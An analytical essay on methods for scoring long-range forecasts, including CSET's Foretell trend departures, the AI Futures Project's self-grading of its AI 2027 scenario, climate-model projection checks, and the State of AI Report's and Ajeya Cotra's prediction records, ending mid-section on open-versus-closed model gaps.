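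They then listed predictors, meaning trends that should show up early if a scenario is on its way. Nobody can observe "US-China tensions" directly, so they chose four metrics for that predictor: the value of trade, the share of O visas (for people with extraordinary abilities) that goes to Chinese citizens, Americans' unfavourable views of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. In total, they used eleven metrics for five predictors.

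For each metric, CSET extrapolated the past data by exponential smoothing. This method keeps a running estimate of a series' level ℓ and its slope b, the amount by which it rises or falls at each step. When a new observation y arrives, the estimates become

ℓ_new = αy + (1 − α)(ℓ + b)

b_new = β(ℓ_new − ℓ) + (1 − β)b,

where α and β lie between 0 and 1. The higher they are, the faster old data lose their influence. The extrapolation is a straight line from the latest level at the latest slope, with an interval around it that is wider if the series has been erratic. CSET used a version that can also include a seasonal pattern, the same one that Excel uses according to Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS function*.

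Foretell's members saw the past data and forecast the next value. CSET calculated how far their average forecast departed from the extrapolation, then averaged the departures for each predictor. For tensions, the departures were 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for airspace, with positive values meaning more tension. The simple average is 0.6. Page and colleagues also tried weights of 50% for trade, 10% for airspace and 20% for each of the other two, which gives about 0.8. Swapping the weights on trade and airspace would give 0.4. The average can therefore double without any change in the forecasts, a problem common to all indices of this kind.

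Page and colleagues chose not to average the predictors into a number for each scenario, because they thought this would add more error than insight. Instead they looked at the direction of each predictor. The crowd expected tensions and defence spending on AI to rise faster than the extrapolations, which fits both high-tension scenarios, so Page and colleagues called those two the most likely. Averaging each scenario's predictors with equal weights would have put Virtually Integrated first at 0.9, ahead of Tense Economic-Security Balance at 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized at −0.9. That ranking would have depended on one metric. The forecast for remote software jobs had a departure of 5.2, far larger than any other, and growth in remote work was a sign of Virtually Integrated.

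### US-China trade in 2020

Departures become scores once the real figures arrive. For US-China trade in goods in 2020, the extrapolation was $635 billion, with an interval of $151 billion. The crowd's average forecast was $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. So

forecast departure = (510 − 635) / 151 = −0.8

actual departure = (560 − 635) / 151 = −0.5.

The difference, 0.3, is the crowd's error. The extrapolation's error is 0.5, because it implies a departure of zero.

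Both departures are measured from the same extrapolation, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The crowd's error is therefore |510 − 560| / 151, an ordinary absolute error divided by the width of the interval. The extrapolated value matters only as a competing forecast to compare with the crowd's. Dividing both errors by the interval's width doesn't change which forecast has the smaller error on a single question, but it determines how much each question counts in an average across several.

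### The test on 16 metrics

In March 2021 CSET applied this calculation to all 16 Foretell trend questions that had resolved. The crowd's mean error was 0.34, compared with about 0.55 for the extrapolations. The crowd did better on eight questions and worse on three. The errors differed by less than 0.1 on the other five, which CSET counted as ties. If the two methods were equally good, the crowd would win at least eight of the eleven questions that weren't ties about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the crowd is better.

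CSET urged caution because the sample was small, the questions covered periods of different lengths, and some questions stayed open after the period they covered had begun. On the trade question, for example, forecasters could see that trade had reached $280 billion by the end of July, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020), an archived copy of the question. That was an average of $40 billion a month, and trade would have had to average $71 billion a month for the rest of the year to reach the extrapolated figure. For the questions most at risk of this problem, CSET recalculated the crowd's forecasts from an earlier date and found no material difference.

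Four of the largest misses came in two related pairs, so the test contained fewer than 16 independent trials. The crowd expected the Department of Defense to spend much more on AI contracts and grants than the extrapolations implied, but it spent less. The crowd also expected funding for facial recognition companies and critical media coverage of the technology to stay on trend, but both fell. CSET found these misses useful for identifying where conventional wisdom was wrong.

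An archived copy of the same post has different results. CSET reports mean errors of 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the extrapolations there, with nine wins, two losses and five ties for the crowd, and no longer lists defence spending among the shared misses. Late data probably explain the difference. The question on defence contracts resolved only on 26 April 2021, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), and the archived results put that spending above the extrapolation instead of below it. With nine wins out of eleven, excluding ties, the probability of the crowd doing so well by luck drops from 11% to 3%, a change that a single revised question could account for.

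The archived version also lists the result for every metric. Remote software jobs account for about a third of the crowd's total lead, and visas for Chinese citizens for another sixth. Both probably reflect the pandemic, which forecasters had read about but which had barely begun to affect the past data. Without those two metrics, the crowd's mean error is still lower, at 0.24 compared with 0.40.

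Human forecasters did less well in a larger tournament. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative gave 86 teams of social scientists past data on subjects such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, and asked for monthly forecasts for a year. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical rules. Foretell's result may therefore depend heavily on its year and its choice of questions.

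### An erratic past makes later errors look small

Three years of the trade series show how the measure behaves (all figures are in billions of dollars):

| Year | Extrapolation | Interval | Previous year's value | Crowd forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 669 | 71 | 659 | none | 560 |
| 2020 | 635 | 151 | 560 | 510 | 560 |
| 2021 | 647 | 156 | 560 | 505 | 657 |

Trade was worth $560 billion in both 2019 and 2020, but the departure shrank from −1.5 to −0.5. The extrapolation was slightly lower in 2020, but most of the change came from the interval, which more than doubled because the fall in 2019 had made the series look erratic. With the old interval, the departure in 2020 would have been −1.1.

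The wider interval also shrinks forecasters' scaled errors. In the October 2020 brief, Page and colleagues used the crowd's forecast for 2021 as their main example of an expected departure. Trade came in about $152 billion higher than that forecast, an error of 1.0 with the new interval but 2.1 with the old one. A metric that has just been through an upheaval therefore counts for less in an average, just when people most want to know what it will do next. Giving erratic series less weight makes some sense because they are harder to forecast, but one bad year can make a series look much harder to forecast than it is.

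It is also unclear what CSET meant by the "size" of an interval. Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS.CONFINT function* explains that Excel gives the interval as a radius, the distance from the centre to the edge. If CSET used the full width, an outcome at the edge has a departure of 0.5, and at least five of the 16 outcomes fell outside their intervals. If it used the radius, an outcome at the edge has a departure of 1, and two fell outside. With accurate 95% intervals, an average of 0.8 would fall outside. Either way, the extrapolations were probably overconfident about 2020, and CSET used the size of their intervals as the unit for measuring everyone's errors.

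### The choice of baseline

Exponential smoothing is one possible baseline, but the simplest is to assume that next year will be the same as this year. For trade in 2020, that rule gives $560 billion, which is almost exactly right. The crowd, with an error of 0.3, beat exponential smoothing that year but clearly lost to the simpler rule. In 2021, the simpler rule was wrong by $97 billion and exponential smoothing by only about $10 billion. The crowd did worse than both. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd's average forecast had risen only to $524 billion by the time the 2021 question closed, and the crowd gave a 9% probability to the correct range, above $640 billion.

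Page and colleagues anticipated this sort of objection, replying that they were interested only in big changes, which "should not be sensitive to debatable technical choices". The fall in trade in 2019 partly supports them, since both baselines were about $100 billion too high. But the size of the fall relative to the interval is less robust. CSET calls departures between 0.3 and 1 moderate and those above 1 large, though it admits these boundaries are arbitrary. With the interval from 2020, the fall in 2019 would have been −0.7, which is moderate. The reply also applies to little of the 16-metric test, because only two of the actual departures were large.

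A more basic problem with gradual change is that exponential smoothing adapts to it. Suppose people make 90% of the important decisions in some industry and the figure drops by three points every year. After a few years the extrapolation will include the drop, so the departure will be close to zero each year even as the figure falls to 60% over a decade. Trend departure measures surprise relative to recent experience, so it can completely miss a steady loss of human influence. One remedy is to stop updating the baseline after a chosen date and compare every later year with it. But the interval around a fixed extrapolation widens over time, so a steady loss may still take years to stand out.

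Exponential growth causes the opposite problem. If a quantity goes from 10 to 20 to 40, a straight line through the last two points gives 60, but steady doubling gives 80. The quantity will tend to show a positive departure from a straight-line extrapolation year after year, even though its growth rate never changes. Taking logarithms before extrapolating solves this, as it does for time horizons.

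Any baseline also needs past data that stay the same. The question behind the brief's departure of 5.2 was never scored. CSET had told forecasters that 11.6% of software job postings allowed remote work in the third quarter of 2020, when the true figure was 8.4%. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2020) records that an administrator voided the question because the error had probably led forecasters to guess too high. The wrong figure appeared after the brief was published, so it doesn't explain the 5.2. CSET reissued its questions about defence spending for the second half of 2021 and had to void those too. The supplier had filled in missing past data on grants, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and CSET lost access to the data on contracts.

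### No credit for honest uncertainty

Foretell's members gave probabilities for five ranges, but CSET reduced these to a single average before calculating the departure. For trade in 2020, the crowd gave 28% to figures of $450 billion or less and 12% to figures above $600 billion. Someone certain that the answer would be $510 billion would have received the same error of 0.3.

The CRPS would have scored them differently. If the crowd's probabilities are spread evenly within each range, its CRPS is about $36 billion, compared with $50 billion for the person who was certain. The extrapolation should be scored the same way, because it came with an interval. Treated as a bell curve, it scores about $54 billion if the $151 billion is the interval's full width, or $45 billion if it is the radius. The crowd does better in both cases, but if the $151 billion is the radius, its lead is smaller than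 the one CSET reported. Dividing each CRPS by the width of the interval would keep the common scale and give forecasters a reason to report their uncertainty honestly, but it would not fix the problems with the width or the baseline.

### The three scenarios in 2025

Of the three scenarios, Tense Economic-Security Balance came closest to what happened. US goods exports to China fell by 25.8% in 2025 and imports by 29.7%, to a combined $414.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026). Both governments also used export controls against each other. The AI industry boomed, as the revenue figures in the AI Digest survey showed, whereas Domestic & Securitized, as first described in Aiken and Page's *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (2020), had private money for speculative AI projects drying up. The fit isn't perfect,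 since the two governments were still negotiating over tariffs and the US had agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

Page and colleagues had named this scenario as one of the two most likely. They expected trade, their main example, to stay depressed, but it rose to about $657 billion in 2021 and set a record in 2022, according to *What decoupling?* (Flatley 2023). Anyone checking the scenarios at that point would have counted trade as evidence for Virtually Integrated.

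The metric was partly to blame. High inflation had raised the dollar value of trade in 2022, while the number of laptops, smartphones and games consoles that the US imported from China fell, according to ChinaFile. China's share of US imports fell from 22% in mid-2018 to 17% by the end of 2022 and 9% in 2025. A question about that share would have indicated rising tensions throughout.

Remote work was misleading in a different way. Thier (2023) reported in *Remote jobs are vanishing. Workers are rushing to apply before they’re gone* that the share of LinkedIn job postings allowing remote work rose from under 10% in January 2021 to over 20% in March 2022, then fell to 14% by November. The crowd was right to expect a large departure, but the surge partly reversed, and the easing of US-China tensions that was supposed to accompany it in Virtually Integrated didn't happen.

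Page and colleagues never gave the three scenarios probabilities, so their main conclusion can't be given a Brier score. Even with the 2025 figures, someone has to judge which scenario fits best.

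## Grading a scenario by its pace and by verdicts on its statements

CSET's scenarios described 2025 in general terms, which left later readers little to check. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, has many more dates and figures. The project is a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the AI Digest. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. During 2027 its AI systems fully automate coding, take over research on their own successors and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The group has since graded the scenario's figures by how quickly the world is moving along the predicted path, and it has given the descriptions verdicts such as "seems correct".

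### The pace ratio

A *pace ratio* is the speed of observed change divided by the speed that a scenario predicted, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Suppose the scenario begins at time t₀, and at time t the world has reached the level that the scenario placed at time s. Then

pace ratio = (s − t₀) / (t − t₀).

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The increase took two or three months in the scenario, depending on the exact dates, and about six months in reality, so the ratio of scenario time to real time is between 0.3 and 0.5.

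A grader can also compare the predicted and actual changes over the same period. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the ratio of actual to predicted change is 0.19.

The two calculations agree if the predicted path is a straight line, but not if it is exponential. Suppose a scenario predicts that a quantity will double every six months, from 100 to 400 in a year, but it only reaches 200. The quantity took twelve months to reach the level predicted for six months, a ratio of 0.5. But it gained 100 instead of 300, a ratio of 0.33. On a log scale, both calculations give 0.5.

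### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026 the group graded 15 numerical predictions and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged the ratios of actual to predicted pace within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference comes from compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven had averaged exactly 1, the other eight would have needed to average only 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75.

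The group preferred the lower figures because it is mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and other measures track capability more directly. This reason is sensible, but it appears in a footnote to the grading. Publishing the weights with the scenario would have removed any suspicion that the group chose them to fit the results, although the average it chose made its scenario look worse.

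The choice of reference path mattered even more for time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete. The group used the version with an 80% success rate. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a path from the group's forecasting model of April 2025. That path was a central one among the simulated futures in which AI becomes a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, as in the story. The same data gave a ratio of 0.66 when compared with the curve on a graph that the group had shared with readers, which contained an error.

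The first path should be used to judge the model's quality, but the second should be used to score what the group told the public, because otherwise forecasters could correct a path after seeing the data. The group reported both, so readers can at least choose.

The future path is no better defined. On an AI 2027 schedule, the older model's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 is about three working weeks (roughly 120 hours), while on the path the group drew by hand for its newer model it is about a working year (roughly 2,000 hours). One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reasonably asked which of the two was the prediction.

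### The August 2026 regrade

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, again depending on the metrics and the type of average. Progress may well have sped up, but the group had also changed what it counted. It dropped old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025. It also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's compute, for which the group had too little data.

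SWE-bench had been far behind schedule, so dropping it should raise the average, while dropping compute predictions that were mostly on schedule probably lowers it. Someone would have to apply the February method to the August data to find out how much of the rise reflects faster progress.

Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but less so for scoring the forecasters, who could then erase any early miss by waiting a few months.

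A different problem affects *uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes the software side of AI research. In February the pace ratio for uplift was only about 0.17, because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. After the scenario came out, METR released the results of a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, and the group decided that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the story.

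Suppose, for example, that a scenario predicts uplift will rise from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, but researchers later conclude that it started at 1.0 and rose to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, uplift has gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, a ratio of 0.17. Measured from the revised starting point, it has gained 0.25, a ratio of 0.83.

In a discussion with readers, the group said that this "arguably" made the grade too harsh. It does if the grade is meant to measure speed. But a reader who used the scenario to judge how much AI would help researchers by the end of 2025 was off by the whole gap, so a fair grading would report the errors in level and speed separately. Both would still be rough because, as one reader pointed out, almost all the evidence on uplift consists of people's own impressions, which METR's trial had shown to be unreliable.

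The scenario's biggest miss in August was on public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey the group had chosen showed no progress. The group wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier. That may be right, but forecasters who question only the measures on which they score badly will inflate their grades over time. A better reason to leave salience out of a forecast of AI progress is that public attention has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, though salience should still count in a grade for the scenario as a whole.

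### From a ratio to a date

To turn the ratio into a forecast, the group stretches the scenario's calendar. Its example is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group dates this milestone to the start of 2027 in the scenario and starts the clock in April 2025 (2025.25). At 75% of the predicted pace, the new date is

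2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 ≈ 2027.6,

or about the beginning of August 2027. The same formula gives these dates for the other averages:

| Grading | Pace ratio | New date for the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| February, by category (low) | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| February, by category (high) | 0.66 | November 2027 |
| February, mean of all predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| February, median of all predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 |
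| August, low | 0.70 | October 2027 |
| August, high | 0.90 | March 2027 |

The four February dates come from the same 15 predictions, yet they span eleven months.

The formula also assumes that the pace stays constant. At a constant 65%, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the group expected compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, and after adjusting for this, it got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

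A harder problem is that the most important part of the scenario hasn't been tested. AI 2027 ends in superintelligence because AI speeds up AI research, and most of the first year and a half of data comes from before that feedback could have much effect. A world heading for a takeoff and one heading for a plateau could have had the same pace ratio in 2025. The group made a similar point in February, guessing that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

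Kokotajlo took some reassurance from the agreement between several methods. In August the group estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue. All three gave similar dates, as did the stretched calendar. However, the February grading had included the same three metrics, so the calendar is hardly a fourth independent method. The other three also depend on guesses by the same few people. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from a simplified uplift model before choosing his own uplift figures. Kokotajlo gave the calendar little weight, moving his forecast one month earlier because of it. His median had already drifted later during 2025, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), and then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 at the start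 of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Self-grading matters most for figures that the group has to estimate. Anyone can look up OpenAI's valuation, but the group made its own estimates of uplift and of the largest training run. It publishes its calculations in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can at least substitute their own numbers.

A pace ratio also can't show whether a forecaster was wrong by more than they should have expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves "highly uncertain" when they announced AI 2027, but the scenario is a single path with no range around it. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, whereas the scenario puts it in March 2027. By the stretching formula, his median implied a pace of about 0.4 at most. A measured pace of 0.65 is slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's median implied. To make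 the grade a proper score, the authors would have to give a probability distribution for the pace, which anyone could score with the CRPS on a log scale.

### Input errors and model errors

A scenario can unfold more slowly than predicted because its writers misjudged how much compute companies would build, or because they misjudged what AI could do with it. Climate scientists have a way to separate these two kinds of error. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with observed temperatures up to 2017.

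Such a projection has two parts. The modeller assumes a path for *forcing*, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. The model then calculates how much the planet warms in response. Modellers can't be expected to predict economic growth and energy policy, so Hausfather and colleagues scored the response separately. They divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing from human activity, and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

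implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF.

A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Of the 17 projections, 10 met this test on temperature alone and 14 met it on the implied response.

The best-known case is Scenario B from a 1988 paper by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues. It overestimated later warming by about 54%. That gives a pace ratio of 1/1.54 ≈ 0.65, the same as the headline figure for AI 2027. But the scenario's forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. On a log scale, slightly more than half of the original error came from the inputs.

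Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 minus its error divided by the error of assuming no change. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does worse than "no change" scores below 0. Scenario B scored 0.48 on temperature and 0.79 on the implied response. If the predicted path is close to a straight line on the chosen scale, a pace ratio r below 1 converts into roughly the same score as 2 − 1/r. A pace of 0.65 gives 0.46, and a pace of 0.5 gives 0, so a forecast of no change is more accurate than a scenario when the world moves at less than half the scenario's pace. For AI, "no change" is an easy baseline to beat, and an extrapolation of past growth would be fairer.

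Separating the errors can also reveal forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons. Several models from the 1970s responded too strongly to forcing because their atmosphere adjusted instantly, with no delay for the oceans to warm. Carbon dioxide was the only influence they included, so their forcing was somewhat low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, for example, scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on the implied response.

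The method can mislead when forcing stops rising. Hansen's Scenario C used the same model as Scenario B but held forcing roughly constant after 2000. Because warming lags behind forcing, dividing warming by forcing made the response look too strong, and Scenario C failed the test. Short records are also a problem. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data were too few.

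The economist Ross McKitrick thinks that many of the other records are also too short. On a blog known for its scepticism about mainstream climate science, McKitrick (2020) argued that temperature and forcing behave too differently for a simple regression of one on the other, because temperature tends to return to a steady trend after a disturbance, whereas forcing can drift away from its trend without returning. In his view, ignoring this mismatch made the confidence intervals for the implied response too narrow, so he compared year-to-year changes for the later projections instead. The models still didn't differ significantly from observations, but the intervals for the observed response were now wide enough to include both zero and implausibly high values. McKitrick concedes that his approach discards a lot of information and may therefore exaggerate the uncertainty. Still, a projection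 can pass a consistency test because the data are too weak to reject it, and AI 2027 has a much shorter record than any of these models.

For AI, compute could serve as the forcing. Suppose a scenario has compute doubling four times and time horizons doubling eight times. If compute doubles three times and horizons six, the pace ratio is 0.75, but horizons still doubled twice for each doubling of compute, as predicted. If compute doubles four times and horizons six, the ratio is also 0.75, but because the scenario overestimated how much horizons would grow with compute.

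The February grading suggests the second kind of error, since compute grew mostly on schedule while several other measures lagged. The size of the largest training run may have lagged too, however. The group was extremely unsure, but its best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a year without a substantially larger run would be a big shortfall in an important input.

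Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, known as Bio Anchors, is a clearer example. In a retrospective quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy. But she had expected better algorithms to make AI training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Alexander traced the error to a study of progress on one fairly easy task.

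This separation is harder for AI. Physicists can calculate the forcing from carbon dioxide without looking at the temperature record, whereas researchers measure algorithmic progress mostly by how much less compute a given level of capability now requires. Compute isn't independent of capability either, because companies buy more of it when their AI is selling well. If AI starts to do much of the research, the two will become even harder to separate. AI 2027 itself predicted compute, so any error in that prediction counts against its dates, even if it doesn't count against the rest of the reasoning.

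Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. The new condition is clearer, but it could make the forecasts very hard to score. Climate scientists can measure emissions and correct for them, but nobody can measure how fast AI would have advanced without a particular law or a company's decision to hold back. If the Automated Coder arrives later than forecast, the group could blame politics. To prevent that, it would have to say in advance which events count as a slowdown and how much delay to allow for each.

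### Verdicts on written predictions

Much of AI 2027 contains no numbers, but its written predictions can still be labelled correct, partly correct or wrong, a method called *verdict grading*. In February the AI Futures Project went through the scenario's account of 2025 almost sentence by sentence and found most of it on pace. For example, it judged correct the prediction that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to get people to use them widely. It also recorded some misses, such as the prediction that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The group thought the real gap between the leading American companies was two months at most. In August it added that China had not combined its AI companies into a national project, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

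Some of the successes showed little forecasting skill. The scenario describes at length how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour. That was already true in April 2025, and the group admitted that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Counting correct sentences gives it as much credit as a surprising prediction. One remedy is to collect other people's probabilities in advance and reward forecasters only for improving on them. With the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 95% to something that everyone else puts at 95% gains nothing. A forecaster who gives 60% to something that others put at 20% gains ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1 if it happens, and loses ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.7 if it doesn't.

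Readers disputed several verdicts. The group had said that AI's ability to help with biological weapons seemed on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level, which was evidence of caution more than of capability. Another asked how statements about "Agent-1", OpenBrain's new model in late 2025, could be mostly correct when the group's own graph showed that no real AI yet had a time horizon long enough to be Agent-1. The verdicts might depend on whether the grader treats these statements as describing the best AI available or AI at a certain level of capability.

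An independent observer in Hamburg has tracked 53 predictions from AI 2027. At one count, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The observer reported that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share falls to 26% if only confirmed predictions count. The same 27 make up 61% of the total if the predictions not yet testable are excluded, and 87% if the emerging ones are excluded too.

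None of the six labels means "wrong". A prediction that fails can only be labelled "behind", so the scheme always allows the defence that it will come true eventually. The tracker did show that benchmark scores were late while some of the dangers were early, a pattern that a single pace ratio would hide. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software about a year before the scenario's AI developed a comparable ability.

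### Partial credit and strict deadlines

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, uses a much stricter clock. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. By the State of AI Report (2026)'s count, it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. How well it did depends on what a partial is worth:

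| Predictions made in | Graded | Partials count as misses | Half credit | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 10 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 predictions had the lowest rate of full hits of any year, but half were partials, so they were slightly above average if partials count as hits. One of the partials was a prediction of a US backlash against data centres. The backlash came and data centres became a campaign issue, but the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* gave only partial credit because the prediction had also included an effect on the 2026 election results. Readers might call this a hit or a miss depending on whether they care about public opinion or elections. The report could have avoided this problem by making two separate predictions.

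The one-year deadline penalises forecasts of slow changes. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. The report defends the deadline by arguing that a forecast has to be able to fail by a set date. But this grading treats a correct trend that took three extra years the same as one that never existed. For a gradual change, it would be more informative to keep the miss and also record how late the event was.

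The forecasters say they avoid easy predictions and choose unlikely, specific events, which would make a hit rate of 48% impressive. But they don't publish probabilities, so nobody can check this claim. Counting partials as misses, their Brier score would be 0.25 if they had given every prediction a 50% chance and 0.43 if they had given each one a 90% chance.

Cotra attached probabilities to her predictions for 2026. In each of five areas, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August she reviewed all ten predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

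Two of the easier tasks were clearly done. AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might, and had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody's AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests. Three cases were less clear:

- **A child's birthday party.** Fable thought that AI had probably organised one without anybody documenting it. Sol thought not. Cotra leaned towards Sol but called the case unclear.
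- **A simple computer game from a one-paragraph prompt.** Both models thought this had probably happened, citing games on sale that AI had made almost entirely. Cotra suspected that people had given those games more help than one paragraph.
- **A publishable mathematics paper.** AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could write up the results well enough for a top journal. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, so she considered the prediction "beaten in spirit".

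These three verdicts largely determine her score. Suppose the year had ended in August and every task that AI had clearly not yet managed counted as a failure. If AI gets credit for the party and the game but not the paper, her average Brier score is 0.10. If it gets credit for the paper but not the other two, her score is 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% every time. If it gets credit for all three, her score is 0.16, which is what she should expect if her probabilities were right.

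Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, a pace ratio of 1.3–1.5, though she based this on overall impression rather than a formula. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate from the same month that progress was at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, because her January forecasts predicted slower progress than AI 2027 did. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

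If judges disagree as Fable and Sol did, a grading should include how often they disagreed. Raw agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. Suppose two judges each mark 80% of statements as correct. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the judges agree on 80% of statements, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38, which is fairly weak. None of these gradings includes such a figure.

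### Resolving by principle

Cotra's phrase "beaten in spirit" raises the question of whether a judge should follow the wording of a prediction or its intent. David Manheim, in *Systematizing Epistemics*, compares this to a choice in accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, and more have to be added whenever someone finds a loophole. International accounting relies more on broad principles, such as representing a company's finances accurately, and trusts accountants to apply them. Rules make the outcome predictable and are safer when nobody trusts the judge, but principles adapt better to cases nobody foresaw.

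Most forecasting questions rely on rules, which Manheim thinks serves forecasters better than readers. A question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020, for example, could become one about how quickly governments rolled out tests. He would still have the judge follow clear wording, and go by the question's intent when the wording is ambiguous. Question writers should therefore state their intent and name the final judge in advance. If a source stops publishing and recommends a successor, the judge should normally use the successor, because the question was about the world, not the source.

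In the discussion under the post, one forecaster reasonably objected that people disagree about which wordings are clear, so they can also dispute whether a question has been interpreted or changed. He had become less comfortable using the betting site Polymarket after it changed, he thought, the criteria for a question about the US election. He doubted that a flexible approach could work outside a small group of like-minded people. Manheim agreed that uncertainty about the outcome can sometimes be worse than a resolution that misses the point, but thought that rigid rules were a particular problem for long-term questions.

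Flexibility would help most with gradual trends, because measures become less useful over the years, as METR's tasks did. The AI Futures Project, for example, has doubts about its salience survey. Switching to another measure in 2026 would have been legitimate if the group had said in 2025 that the survey stood for how much the public thinks about AI, and had named an outsider to choose a replacement if it stopped working. Without those steps, the forecasters would be choosing a new measure themselves after the old one had counted against their forecast.

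The same approach could provide outcomes for claims that have no agreed measure. In 2035, a panel could judge how much influence voters still have over legislation, using a written statement of the question's purpose and examples of high and low influence. Several members would need to judge separately so that any disagreement was visible. If they relied on AI models for evidence and advice, as Cotra did for her much simpler questions, it would be hard to know how much of the verdict was their own.

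## Capability diffusion as a test of trend scoring

Capability diffusion is easier to score than human influence, because the data already exist. Testers compare rival developers' models within weeks of their release, and government agencies regularly ask firms and workers whether they use AI. A few forecasts of AI adoption have also reached their target dates.

### The gap between open and closed models

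Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer. To measure how quickly capabilities spread from closed models to open ones, analysts usually take the best open model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between their releases.

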